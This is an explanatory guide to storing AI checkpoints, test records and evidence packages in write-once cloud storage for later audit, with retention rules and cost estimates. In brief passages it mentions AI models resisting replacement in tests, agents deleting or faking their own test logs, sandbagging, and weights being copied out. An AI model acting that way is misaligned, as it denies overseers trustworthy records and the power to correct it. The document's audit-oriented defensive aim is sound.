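# Keeping AI model checkpoints in write-once storage for later audit

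## What write-once storage is and what a later audit needs from it

Write-once storage lets people read data any number of times but prevents anyone from changing or deleting it until a set date. It is often called WORM, for "write once, read many". Stockbrokers have used it for decades to keep records that a regulator may ask to see, and large cloud companies now sell it as a setting on their ordinary storage. An AI developer can use the same setting to keep its models, and records of how it tested them, for an auditor to examine much later.

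Suppose that in 2026 a laboratory tests a model for dangerous capabilities, finds nothing alarming and releases it. In 2028 an auditor asks whether the laboratory released the same model it tested. The two could differ for innocent reasons, such as another week of training after the tests or an engineer uploading the wrong file. The difference could also be deliberate. The people who ran the tests may have left by then, and the auditor has to work from whatever the laboratory stored.

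A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's state that training software saves at intervals, so that a crash does not waste the whole run. It consists mostly of numbers, including the model's *weights*, often many billions of them, which training adjusts and which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Two checkpoints from the same run can have identical file names and sizes and still behave differently.

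An auditor can quickly check whether the tested and released weights are the same by comparing their *hashes*. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. With SHA-256, a common method, the value is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same value. If the hashes match, the files are the same. If they differ, the model may still be essentially the same, since converting the weights to another number format also changes the hash. The comparison is only possible if the 2026 file still exists and the auditor has some reason to believe it is the one the laboratory tested.

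### Objects, names and versions

Cloud archives usually sit in an object store, the best known of which is the Simple Storage Service (S3) from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS's *What is Amazon S3?* defines an object as a file and the metadata that describes it, such as the date it was last modified. Each object is stored in a container called a bucket and has a name, or key, within it. A standard bucket has no folders, although a key like "run-7/step-90000/weights-001" looks like a path through them. Google Cloud's store works in much the same way. It treats the slashes as part of the name, and its tools show folders for convenience. An auditor who asks for "the checkpoint folder" is therefore asking for every object whose key begins with a certain string, and an object can be removed from that group without leaving any trace on the others.

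Object stores traditionally do not let users change part of an object in place, as they could with a file on a laptop. All Things Distributed's *In S3 simplicity is table stakes* (2025) describes the core of S3 as four commands (PUT, GET, DELETE and LIST) over immutable objects. Users of Google's store cannot append to an object or shorten it; they can only upload a whole replacement. Readers get the old object until the upload finishes and the new one after that.

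Google Cloud Storage gives each version of an object a generation number. S3 gives each a version ID if the customer has turned on versioning, which also keeps the older versions. The bucket, name and version together identify one fixed set of bytes. A test report that cites only "run-7/final" may no longer identify the model that was tested, because a name without a version refers to the newest object. Objects already in an S3 bucket when versioning is turned on have the version ID "null", so it is better to turn it on before storing the first checkpoint.

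Object stores replace data instead of editing it in place. *S3 Files and the changing face of S3* (Warfield, 2026) attributes this to differences in how programs use files and objects. Programs use files to communicate. For example, one program can append to a log while another reads it and sees the change almost at once. Tools built around object stores instead work with whole objects. They check a download against its hash, and they start the next job, such as copying the data to another region, when the store sends a notification that a whole object has arrived. An edit to the middle of an object would disrupt both steps.

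Warfield's team at Amazon tried to merge files and objects into a single system but gave up around the end of 2024. It eventually launched S3 Files, which lets programs treat a bucket as a file system. S3 Files collects their edits in a separate layer and later writes whole objects back to S3, replacing the existing objects rather than editing them in place.

### Two meanings of "lock"

Data that cannot change is easy to share. Pat Helland points out in ACM Queue that readers of an immutable data set don't need locks, because nobody can alter it while they work, and that copies stay consistent wherever they are kept. Sharing is harder when a file has a single current version, because if two engineers open the same evaluation settings and each changes a line and saves, the second save overwrites the first. The traditional remedy is a *concurrency lock*, which makes the second writer wait for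 the first.

Object stores traditionally lack a lock to coordinate writers. AWS says S3 has no "object locking for concurrent writers", and when two uploads to the same name collide, the one with the later timestamp takes precedence. AWS's *Building multi-writer applications on Amazon S3 using native controls* describes how developers who needed locking built it outside the store, with a database or a dedicated lock service. In November 2024, AWS (2024) announced a partial substitute that lets a writer tell S3 to accept an update only if the object has not changed since the writer read it. Willison (2024) noted in *Amazon S3 adds new functionality for conditional writes* that Microsoft's and Google's stores could already do this.

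The check covers one object at a time, though, and a large checkpoint may span hundreds. S3 has no built-in way to update several names in one step. If a laboratory reuses names from one checkpoint to the next, someone who downloads the files during an upload can get some from the old checkpoint and some from the new one.

A *retention lock* stops anyone from deleting or overwriting data for a set period. Amazon S3 calls this feature Object Lock, which is separate from object locking for concurrent writers, a feature S3 does not support. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, a lock protects only one version of an object. Anyone with ordinary write permission can still add a newer version under the same name, and the locked version is kept.

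Deletion has a similar quirk. A request to delete the locked version itself fails with an error. A request that gives only the name appears to succeed: S3 puts a "delete marker" on top, and the object drops out of ordinary view although the locked version is still there. The marker has no write-once protection of its own, according to AWS. Helland's ACM Queue article has a question that fits the case: "Is something really immutable when its name can change?" For an auditor the answer is yes, as long as the auditor has the version ID. (Retention locks also come in stricter and looser modes, which belong with the instructions for setting them.)

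### Preventing a change and detecting one

Early write-once discs relied on a physical change, a pattern that a laser burned into a metallic film. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described this process in 1997, when it let brokers keep their records electronically. *EMC Releases Records Retention Storage System* (Boulton, 2003) credits Enron's later shredding of documents with starting the rush for retention products. The shredding and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law on corporate accounting, created demand for larger and faster storage. One candidate was Centera, an archive from the storage company EMC that was released in 2002 and kept each file as an object. ECM Connection (2004) describes a Compliance Edition of Centera aimed at brokers' records and at Sarbanes-Oxley.

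These newer systems used rewritable magnetic disks and relied on built-in code to block changes. Brokers and vendors wanted to know whether such systems still counted as write-once. In *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003), the SEC decided that they did if hardware and software codes integral to the system prevented any alteration for the required period. Passwords and approval policies did not qualify, because they only reduce the risk of alteration. Nor did a hash (a "finger print" computed from the record's content), because it reveals an alteration but does not preserve the original.

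EMC (2003) announced the next month that Centera met the standard. But IBM researchers Hsu, Huang and Ong (2004), who were promoting their own design, argued in *Content Immutable Storage* that feature-rich software on top of rewritable disks gave too little protection against insiders, and that the part that enforces the lock should be small, simple and separate from everything else. A cloud store in 2026 differs from a Centera box, but their concern still applies because a cloud retention lock depends on a very large piece of software that the auditor cannot inspect.

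The 2028 audit needs both a hash and a lock. If the laboratory kept only a hash, the auditor may learn that someone has altered the 2026 weights but have no originals to test. If it used only a lock, the originals should be there, but the auditor has to trust the storage company's claim that the lock held. The auditor can check that claim with a hash from 2026 if the hash has been somewhere the laboratory could not rewrite it, such as with an outside party or in a public log. A hash in an unlocked file next to the weights is of little use, because anyone who replaces the weights can also replace the hash.

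### Four things to establish

Archivists have a settled vocabulary for what makes a record trustworthy. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record* lists authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability, and the US federal rule on electronic records, which FindLaw reproduces, uses the same four words with slightly different meanings. For an audit of a model they come down to this:

1. The record existed at the claimed time.
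2. It is unchanged since then.
3. It is complete, with nothing missing or hidden.
4. It describes the real model.

A retention lock supplies the second for the version it covers until the lock expires, provided the storage company runs it honestly.

Write-once storage gives some help in dating a file. Amazon S3 stamps each version with its creation time, so a version stamped March 2026 existed by then if Amazon's clock and records are right. The stamp shows only the latest date the file could have been made. If a test log is dated January but entered the archive in March, someone could have spent two months editing it.

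Completeness is harder to ensure, because the lock protects only what the laboratory uploaded. It cannot preserve a failed test that nobody uploaded. Stored records may also fail to reach an investigator intact. In *Fossilization*, Hsu and Ong (2004) describe how someone can alter the index so that nobody can find a physically untouchable record, or add software between the archive and the investigator that changes records on the way out. They conclude that write-once storage "by itself effectively offers no value as far as trust is concerned".

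That seems too strong for a cloud store that the auditor can query directly. Listing all versions, not only current objects, will show any data hidden by a delete marker. But an auditor who can see the archive only through the laboratory's own search tool is in the position Hsu and Ong warn about.

The lock does not help with the fourth point, because it preserves the wrong checkpoint or an invented score just as well as a true record. Hsu and Ong largely set this problem aside. They trust records at the moment of creation, partly because people can rarely foresee which record they will later want to falsify. That is reasonable for a broker's trades, but much less so for a dangerous-capability test, where the laboratory knows on the day which result would delay the release. Someone has to tie the record to the model when the test runs, at least by hashing the weights that the test software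 actually loaded.

### Who might alter a record

Careless staff are probably the most common danger. Hsu and Ong mention wrong commands, wrong disks swapped out during repairs, and software bugs. In a laboratory, the likely cause of loss is a script that deletes old checkpoints to save money. A lock protects well against all of these except the disk swaps, which are the storage company's responsibility.

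A dishonest insider has valid credentials and knows which records matter. Hsu and Ong rate this threat above hackers and viruses, and they expect insiders to quietly change selected records, since wholesale destruction would be obvious and suggest guilt. An outside attacker with a stolen password has the same permissions as its owner. The lock protects a record from either attacker if it was in place before they reached the record and their permissions don't let them remove it.

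Write-once storage gives less protection against misconduct by management, a risk that Enron illustrates. A strict lock stops executives from changing or deleting the stored versions, but they still decide what enters the archive, who holds the permissions and how long the retention period runs. They can follow every technical rule and still lock the awkward records for only 90 days.

The newest candidate is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, often with an employee's access rights. Coding agents readily use ordinary file tools, as Warfield observes, and where a bucket is attached as a file system, their changes to the files also change the stored objects. An agent might destroy an unlocked checkpoint while tidying a directory. It might also deliberately delete a log that contradicts a result its score depends on. A strict retention lock prevents both, as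 it would for any other user. But the lock doesn't stop an agent from writing a false log, so an auditor who learns that the model under examination could write to its own test records will want a second source for them.

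## Decide which records to keep and for how long

An AI developer has to choose an end date for every lock it sets, and it can later extend a strict lock but not shorten it. The European, Californian and New York rules for developers of the most capable models all set retention periods, but only for documents about a model, not for its weights. Anthropic has promised to keep weights anyway. Otherwise, developers decide for themselves which checkpoints to keep, and they may only discover a poor choice when an auditor asks for something that no longer exists.

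### The European code

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to help companies meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the code can show they comply with the Act by following it. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

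The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, covers nearly all providers, with an exception for some open-source models. Under Measure 1.1, a provider documents a model by the time it goes on the market, keeps the documents up to date, and retains earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market. Read literally, the ten years run from the model's release, so a document replaced in year nine needs to be kept for only one more year. A cautious developer would count from the release of each updated model instead, because an auditor may care more about the update than about the original.

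Measure 1.3 adds that providers will control the documents for quality and integrity, retain them as evidence of compliance, and protect them from "unintended alterations". It does not require write-once storage. A retention lock would go beyond the measure because it also stops intended alterations, which concern auditors most.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets two more retention periods. It applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Measure 10.1 requires them to write detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger AI systems, the safety evaluations and their results, and the safety measures in place, and to keep these for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Measure 9.4 requires them to keep records of serious incidents for five years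 from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later.

Under Measure 10.1, providers should keep the descriptions up to date, but unlike Measure 1.1, it does not expressly require them to keep superseded versions. A developer might therefore replace the evaluation report from release day with a tidier one written a year later. Saving each revision as a new object version with its own lock prevents this. Under the same measure, providers should also keep track of their key decisions on risk, but the ten-year period does not clearly apply to those records, and providers may wait to compile the material until the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory body for these models) asks for it. By then they may have lost some of it, for example because a former employee's mailbox was deleted.

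A laboratory can also easily set the wrong end date. Suppose it locks an evaluation report on 1 March 2026 for ten years, then releases the model on 15 May. The lock ends on 1 March 2036, but the code's ten years start at release and run until 15 May 2036, so the report is unprotected for the last 75 days. The laboratory can avoid this by extending the lock on release day.

Nobody knows in advance which ordinary logs will matter after an incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, describes the Commission's view that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost or overwritten before the provider notices anything wrong. The Commission therefore wants providers to record such information continuously. For a developer, this means locking each log for a moderate period as it arrives, and extending the lock on the relevant ones after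 an incident.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish certain safety documents but may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security. If they do, they must keep the unredacted information for five years (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law does not specify when the five years begin, though the date of publication is the natural starting point.

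This duty is narrow. A developer that publishes a document in full has nothing to keep under this rule, and the rule doesn't cover a test log that never went into a published document. SB 53 refers to securing weights against theft and tampering, but it has no rule about preserving them.

New York came close to requiring much more. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. That text, which is in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), contained two substantial retention duties:

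- Developers had to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.
- They had to keep information on the tests they ran, and the results, for the same period and in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure".

Neither survived the amendment that the governor negotiated with lawmakers. She signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole earlier article and replaces it with a new one, effective 1 January 2027. The new article's only retention duty is the same as California's, which is to keep unredacted information for five years. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the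 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the transparency reports that the two states require as identical.

For a model released in March 2027 and withdrawn in March 2030, the December text would have required the developer to keep detailed test records until March 2035. Under the amended law, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, but it may delete the underlying test records the next day unless another rule or a court case prevents it. New York's new oversight office can make rules to implement the law and can consider further reporting and publication requirements, but it is unclear whether it could also require developers to keep records.

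Developers can create a stronger duty for themselves by writing a retention schedule into their safety framework. Both states require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and comply with it, so the schedule would have some legal force. In New York, a developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The developer could still loosen the schedule, but in both states it would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

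### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The article does not mention a duty to keep records.

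Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An auditor with no deadline and no guaranteed records is in a weak position. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, is right that an evaluator needs "access to sufficient evidence", and that the accord leaves open who may audit and what independence requires. She does have an interest in stricter rules, because she runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment. An auditor who starts in mid-2027 and asks about a 2026 model can examine only what the company happened to keep. The January standards would be a sensible place for a retention rule.

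Some outside assessors will see models while they are still current. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November 2026 and said this was part of meeting its commitments under the accord. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Assessors who work inside a company depend less on an archive than someone who arrives two years later, but anyone who wants to check their findings afterwards will still need an archive.

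### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four drawbacks of retiring models as the reasons:

1. Some Claude models, in fictional test scenarios, took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object.
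2. Some users value a particular model even after a more capable one arrives.
3. Researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones.
4. Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the reasons.

Audit is not on the list, although research on past models comes close to it. The promise was not designed for audit either, and it leaves gaps. It does not cover a version that Anthropic tested and then abandoned, unless staff had made "significant" use of it, and Anthropic does not define that word. The announcement describes no lock and no right of access for outsiders. The promise would also lapse if the company failed, when investigators might well want the weights.

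Anthropic restated its promise to preserve model weights after it retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company also kept this model available to paying users, and to others on request, but did not commit to doing the same for every model. The cost of serving old models rises roughly with their number, whereas Anthropic calls preserving weights a "low-cost first step".

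A company may keep a model's weights for commercial reasons, such as the chance that customers will want the model back. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users complained so loudly that it quickly brought the older model back (Häggström, *On model weight preservation*). It could do so only because it still had the weights. But this commercial reason doesn't apply to versions that customers never saw.

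The main periods are as follows.

| Record | How long | Source | Are weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, including earlier versions | Until 10 years after the model goes on the market | EU code, Transparency Measure 1.1, via AGORA | No |
| Descriptions of architecture, integration, evaluations and safety measures | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | Measure 10.1, *Code of Practice for GPAI* | No |
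| Serious incident records | 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | Measure 9.4, *Code of Practice for GPAI* | No |
| Information blacked out of published safety documents | 5 years | California SB 53, via AGORA | No |
| The same, from 1 January 2027 | 5 years | Amended RAISE Act, New York State Senate | No |
| Evidence for external auditors | No period reported | White House Accord, Mascellino and Stan | No duty reported |
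| Released models and those in significant internal use | The company's lifetime | Voluntary promise, Anthropic | Yes |

### Whether documents are enough

The EU rules come closest to requiring providers to keep the models themselves. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to request access to models, as well as information about them, since 2 August 2026. But none of the code's retention measures requires a provider to keep weights for such a request, and a provider cannot give access to weights it has deleted. Even New York's December text asked only for enough detail to replicate the testing procedure. A third party could use that detail to run the same test on another model, but would need the original weights to check the original result.

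There is a reasonable case for keeping only documents. Many of an auditor's questions are about what people did or knew, such as whether the laboratory ran the tests it had promised, what its managers knew on release day, and who approved the release. Weights don't record any of this. Documents also cost far less to store than a large checkpoint, and a thief who steals them does not get a working model. With trustworthy hashes, an auditor can confirm that the tested and released weights were identical even after the weights are gone.

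Documents, however, can only report what somebody looked for. Krywko observes in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Haggstrom recalls that after GPT-4 came out in 2023, people kept finding new capabilities in AI models for months after release. He adds that a capable model may deliberately underperform in a test. The EU code's definition of deception includes this behaviour, known as sandbagging. A low score in a 2026 report does not help in either case, but if the weights still exist, an auditor in 2028 can give the same model a better test.

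An auditor with the weights can also check the documents for invented scores, which a lock cannot reveal. The auditor can pick twenty of the recorded tests, run them again under the recorded conditions and compare the scores. Results will vary a little between runs, but a large gap needs an explanation. Staff who know someone may repeat their tests also have less reason to invent results. Being able to check scores this way seems to me the best argument for keeping weights, and it applies even if testing methods never improve.

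Haggstrom agrees that there is a considerable case for keeping weights, but he raises an objection that Anthropic's announcement leaves out. A company might discover, some months after release, that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. It would need to shut the model down at once, and keeping the weights might be reckless because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should not have made the promise. A commenter on his essay suggested a compromise in which such a model would be held offline in a high-security facility, where safety researchers could study it until a set date for permanent deletion.

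The objection probably applies to few models, but it is a bigger problem for a locked archive than for Anthropic's promise, because a company can break a promise in an emergency, while a strict lock would stop it from deleting the weights even with good reason. One answer is to lock documents for the full ten years at the start but lock weights for a shorter period, perhaps two years, and keep extending it. Management could then quietly let the lock on an awkward model run out, so the developer should tell its auditor before any lock on weights expires and keep a locked record of who decided not to extend it and why.

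### Which checkpoints to keep

A developer should keep the weights of every model it released or put to real use internally and every version it evaluated for safety, plus a small sample of training checkpoints. For most other checkpoints, documents and hashes are enough.

Released models include updates that ship under the same product name. According to the EU code's glossary, one model can have many versions, which may differ in their fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), tools or safety measures. Versions that differ only in tools or filters can share one stored copy of the weights, as long as the developer keeps each configuration. If the developer converted the weights to a smaller number format before serving them, it should keep the converted file too, since that is what customers used.

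It is hard to decide which internal models to keep. California and New York both require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a model can matter to a regulator even if no customer uses it. One test is whether the model did real work outside a test environment, such as writing code that went into the company's systems or acting with an employee's access rights. This is clearer than "significant internal use," which is too vague for an engineer who has to decide what a script may delete.

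A developer is most likely to lose the model versions that were evaluated, because many of them are intermediate checkpoints that nobody plans to release. These include copies sent to outside evaluators and versions with the safety measures removed, which testers use to find out what a model can do when it does not refuse. The developer should lock a version's weights when its test starts. If the developer waits for the result, it can keep the checkpoints that passed and let a routine clean-up delete the others.

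A sample of checkpoints from training helps an auditor find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared, and whether the released model came from the run the developer describes. A developer that saves 1,000 checkpoints during a run might keep 20. It should decide how to select most of these before the run begins, for example by keeping one checkpoint at each tenth of the planned training, plus those immediately before and after any change of training method. An outside auditor could choose the rest at random during the run, which would make it harder for the developer to prepare a flattering set.

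Developers should keep the weights of released models as long as the documents that describe them, which for signatories of the EU code means ten years after release. The same period suits versions of those models that were evaluated before release. An abandoned model has no release date, so the date of its last safety test is a sensible starting point. Developers can delete training samples sooner, perhaps two years after release. If a serious incident occurs, the developer should immediately place a legal hold, a lock with no end date, on the weights of the model involved and any surviving samples from its training. Signatories of the EU code are expected to analyze the incident's root cause, and investigators may want to run the model again to find it.

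## Assemble the package for each checkpoint and estimate its cost

A developer should store each checkpoint it keeps in an *evidence package*, which also contains everything an auditor will need to run the checkpoint and find out where it came from. For a model with a trillion parameters, the package is about 2 TB with only the weights and about 14 TB if it also includes the data needed to resume training. Storing two copies of the smaller package for ten years costs roughly $600.

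### What goes into the package

| Item | What it is | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that determine the model's behaviour | Is this the released model, and how does it do on a new test? |
| Full training state | The weights and all other values needed to resume training exactly | Did this stretch of training go as the developer describes? |
| Tokenizer | The rules that split text into numbered pieces for the model | Did the model get the same input in tests and in use? |
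| Configuration | The model's dimensions and number formats, and the training settings | Do the settings match the developer's documents? |
| Code revision | The exact version of the source code | What did the training program actually do? |
| Data manifest | A list of the training files with their sizes and hashes | Did the developer train on a particular data set, such as the test questions? |
| System prompts | Standing instructions that come before each conversation | What had the developer told the model to do or refuse? |
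| Safety filters | Separate programs that block some requests and answers | Would the product have stopped what the bare model does? |
| Serving software | The program that runs the model for customers | Could the way the model ran explain a different result? |
| Container image | A copy of the libraries and system files the software ran with | Can anyone still run it? |

Evaluation records and logs go in as well.

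System prompts and filters are easy to forget because they change often and are usually stored outside the training system. Two services can run weights with the same hash and still behave differently if only one has a filter for questions about pathogens. The package for a released model should therefore include every version of its system prompts and filters, with the dates when each was in use. Some filters are small models, and the package should include their weights too.

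A code revision is usually a short identifier that points into a repository. Someone may delete the repository or rewrite its history before the audit, so the developer should store the source code itself. The developer should also store the container image, not just its name. An image does not include the processors or their driver software, so the developer should record which ones it used. An auditor in 2036 may have to find old hardware or accept small differences in the model's output.

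Software can collect much of this automatically. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype training platform that records each job's data sets, base model, settings, container image and results. The platform hashes the files with SHA-256 and signs the resulting "bill of materials". This record is more trustworthy than a developer's own description because the platform creates it and users cannot run their own code there. But that restriction also limits the prototype to simple classification and regression tasks, which makes it unsuitable for a frontier laboratory. It also covers only training, so the record omits system prompts and filters. A laboratory could build a similar platform, but it would then be signing its own records.

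### What weights alone cannot show

With the weights, the tokenizer, the configuration and working software, an auditor can run new tests on the model but cannot work out from the weights how it was trained. A developer might have skipped some training steps, used a different learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) or added data it did not report, and an auditor would not necessarily be able to tell from the final weights.

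To check a stretch of training, an auditor has to start from a saved state, run the same steps on the same data and compare the result. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, designed such an audit for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. Besides the weights, their checkpoints contain:

- two running averages for each weight, which the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) uses to set the size and direction of the next change
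- the state of the random-number generator
- the position in the learning-rate schedule and the count of optimizer steps
- the position in the training data.

If any of these is missing, training from the same weights can take a different path. A checkpoint with only weights is therefore "insufficient", as Xia and colleagues put it.

The auditor also needs something to compare the rerun's result with. A second full state would add 14 TB, but a hash of the state a hundred steps later takes only 64 characters. The developer would also have to keep the data for those hundred steps. A hash works only if the rerun reproduces every bit, which is hard on large clusters. Xia and colleagues achieved exact reproduction for 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, in fine-tuning runs that changed only a small part of each model. A developer should test exact reproduction on its own system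 before relying on hashes alone.

Full states are therefore most useful for the sample of checkpoints from training. For versions that the developer released or evaluated, the weights and the rest of the package are usually enough.

### The manifest

The *manifest* is a list of every file in the package, with its size and hash. Here is a shortened example for a full training state:

```
package   example-model, step 90000, full state
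created   2026-05-15 09:30 UTC
files     360
omitted   training data (kept in archive "data-2026")

bytes            SHA-256       name
40,000,000,000   4be1...90c7   weights/part-001-of-050
40,000,000,000   d07a...1f3e   state/master-optimizer-001-of-300
2,100,000        83c5...be42   state/random-schedule-position
17,000,000       f61b...0a9d   tokenizer
48,212           29ee...c714   config/model-and-training
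310,000,000      b3f8...6d05   code/source
96,000,000       05d2...e8ab   data/manifest
14,336           c94f...72b1   serving/system-prompts
6,200,000,000    7a10...d3f6   serving/safety-filters
1,400,000,000    3d9b...a508   evaluations/records
21,000,000,000   e85c...4b29   runtime/training-image
23,000,000,000   16b7...f0e3   runtime/serving-image
```

The example leaves out 348 lines for the remaining parts of the weights and training state, and it shortens the hashes. A real manifest lists every file on its own line with its full hash.

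The manifest lets an auditor spot a missing file. The "omitted" line lets the auditor tell whether the developer left something out on purpose or lost it. Since the manifest contains the hashes of all the other files, its own hash identifies the entire package. The developer can commit to all 14 TB by giving an outsider that one hash.

### How large the package is

Training programs commonly store each weight in 2 bytes for fast calculation, so a trillion weights take 2 TB. They also keep a more precise master copy at 4 bytes per weight, because rounding would otherwise erase many small changes. The optimizer's two running averages each take another 4 bytes per weight. The total is 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB. The rest of the training state is tiny by comparison.

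Published figures are close to this. The industry group MLCommons runs MLPerf Storage, a benchmark that measures how quickly storage systems can save and load checkpoints. Its 2025 version used simulated models patterned on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family, plus a larger one:

| Parameters | Checkpoint size |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | 105 GB |
| 70 billion | 912 GB |
| 405 billion | 5.29 TB |
| 1 trillion | 15 TB |

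The checkpoint sizes for the three smaller models come to 13 bytes per parameter, or almost exactly 14 if MLCommons uses binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than decimal ones. Optimizer data makes up 13.2 of the 15 TB in the largest checkpoint.

Estimates for a trillion parameters vary more. A table from OpenSFS (2026), a group that supports an open-source file system, lists 18 TB for the same benchmark model. The model dimensions in that table imply nearly 1.2 trillion parameters, or about 16.6 TB at 14 bytes each. A slide from the conference Future of Memory and Storage lists 13.8 TB for a trillion-parameter GPT model. The benchmark's latest round includes a model with 1.25 trillion parameters, and the speeds and times in StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* imply a checkpoint of 17 to 18 TB. A reasonable planning figure is 14 TB per trillion parameters, but a developer can measure its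 own checkpoints.

A thousand full states take up 14 PB (14,000 TB), and a training run may save many more. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 16,000 processors should save a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes to limit the work lost in a crash. At that rate, a run would produce about 8,400 checkpoints over the 54 days that MLCommons reports for Llama 3, which at 14 TB each would take up 117 PB. Developers normally overwrite most of these soon afterwards. In the plans below, "every checkpoint" means the thousand that a developer might keep anyway for its own research.

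### What three plans cost

AWS's standard storage, which makes files available immediately, costs $0.023 per GB a month for the first 50 TB in the Northern Virginia region. According to Toor, of the storage vendor Cloudian, the price falls to $0.022 for the next 450 TB and $0.021 after that. AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists the cheapest class, Deep Archive, at $0.00099 per GB a month, or about $1 per TB. Object Lock also works in Deep Archive, but users have to request a file and wait for it.

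The table uses these list prices and treats a terabyte as 1,000 GB. AWS bills in binary gigabytes, so the actual bills would be about 7% lower.

| Plan | Size | Standard storage, per year | Deep Archive, per year | Retrieving everything from Deep Archive: fast / slow | Ten-year total, two Deep Archive copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights only | 2 TB | $552 | $24 | $40 / $5 | $600 |
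| Twenty full states | 280 TB | $74,520 | $3,326 | $5,600 / $700 | $84,000 |
| Every checkpoint (1,000 full states) | 14 PB | $3.5 million | $166,000 | $280,000 / $35,000 | $4.2 million |

The ten-year total includes the cost of sending the second copy to another region, one fast retrieval of everything, and a month of standard storage for the retrieved files. The storage charge is easy to miss. AWS's *Amazon S3* explains that a retrieval creates a temporary copy, which AWS bills at the standard rate while still charging for the archived original. Deep Archive's minimum charge of 180 days per object does not affect a developer that locks its files for years.

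Rojas (2026) notes in *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month* that retrieving data can cost 20 times as much as storing it for a month. This hardly matters for an audit archive, because most files will never leave it. An auditor who wants one of the twenty full states would pay $280 for fast retrieval or $35 for slow.

Fast retrieval usually takes up to 12 hours and slow retrieval up to 48, but very large requests take longer. AWS's *Understanding archive retrieval options* gives a limit of 1 to 2 PB a day for each customer account, so the full 14 PB would take one to two weeks. Objects above 5 TB come back at no more than 300 MB per second. A 14 TB checkpoint saved as one object would therefore take about 13 hours, which is one reason to split it into smaller files, as in the example manifest.

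Millions of tiny log files can be expensive to retrieve because AWS also charges for each object retrieved, whatever its size. Fast retrieval of ten million files would cost about $1,000 in request fees. Combining each day's logs into one file avoids this, but the auditor then has to retrieve a whole day's logs to read one entry.

At the rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, the Archive class costs about $0.0012 per GB a month, roughly a fifth more than Deep Archive. Each read from the archive costs another $0.05 per GB, or $100 for the released weights. But archived files are available within milliseconds, with no separate retrieval step, which suits an auditor who wants to inspect a few files without asking the laboratory to schedule anything.

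### The second copy

AWS already spreads Deep Archive data across several physically separate sites within a region. A second copy in another region protects against the loss of the whole region. In AWS's examples, transferring data between American regions costs $0.01 to $0.02 per GB, which comes to at most $40 for the released weights and $280,000 for all the checkpoints together.

Two copies in the same AWS account, however, share an owner and a storage company. Keeping one copy with another company, in an account the laboratory does not control, protects against more risks. The laboratory should upload to each company directly from its own machines, because AWS charges for data sent out to the internet but not for incoming data. In one AWS example from Ireland, the charge is $0.09 per GB. At that rate, copying twenty full states out of AWS would cost about $25,000.

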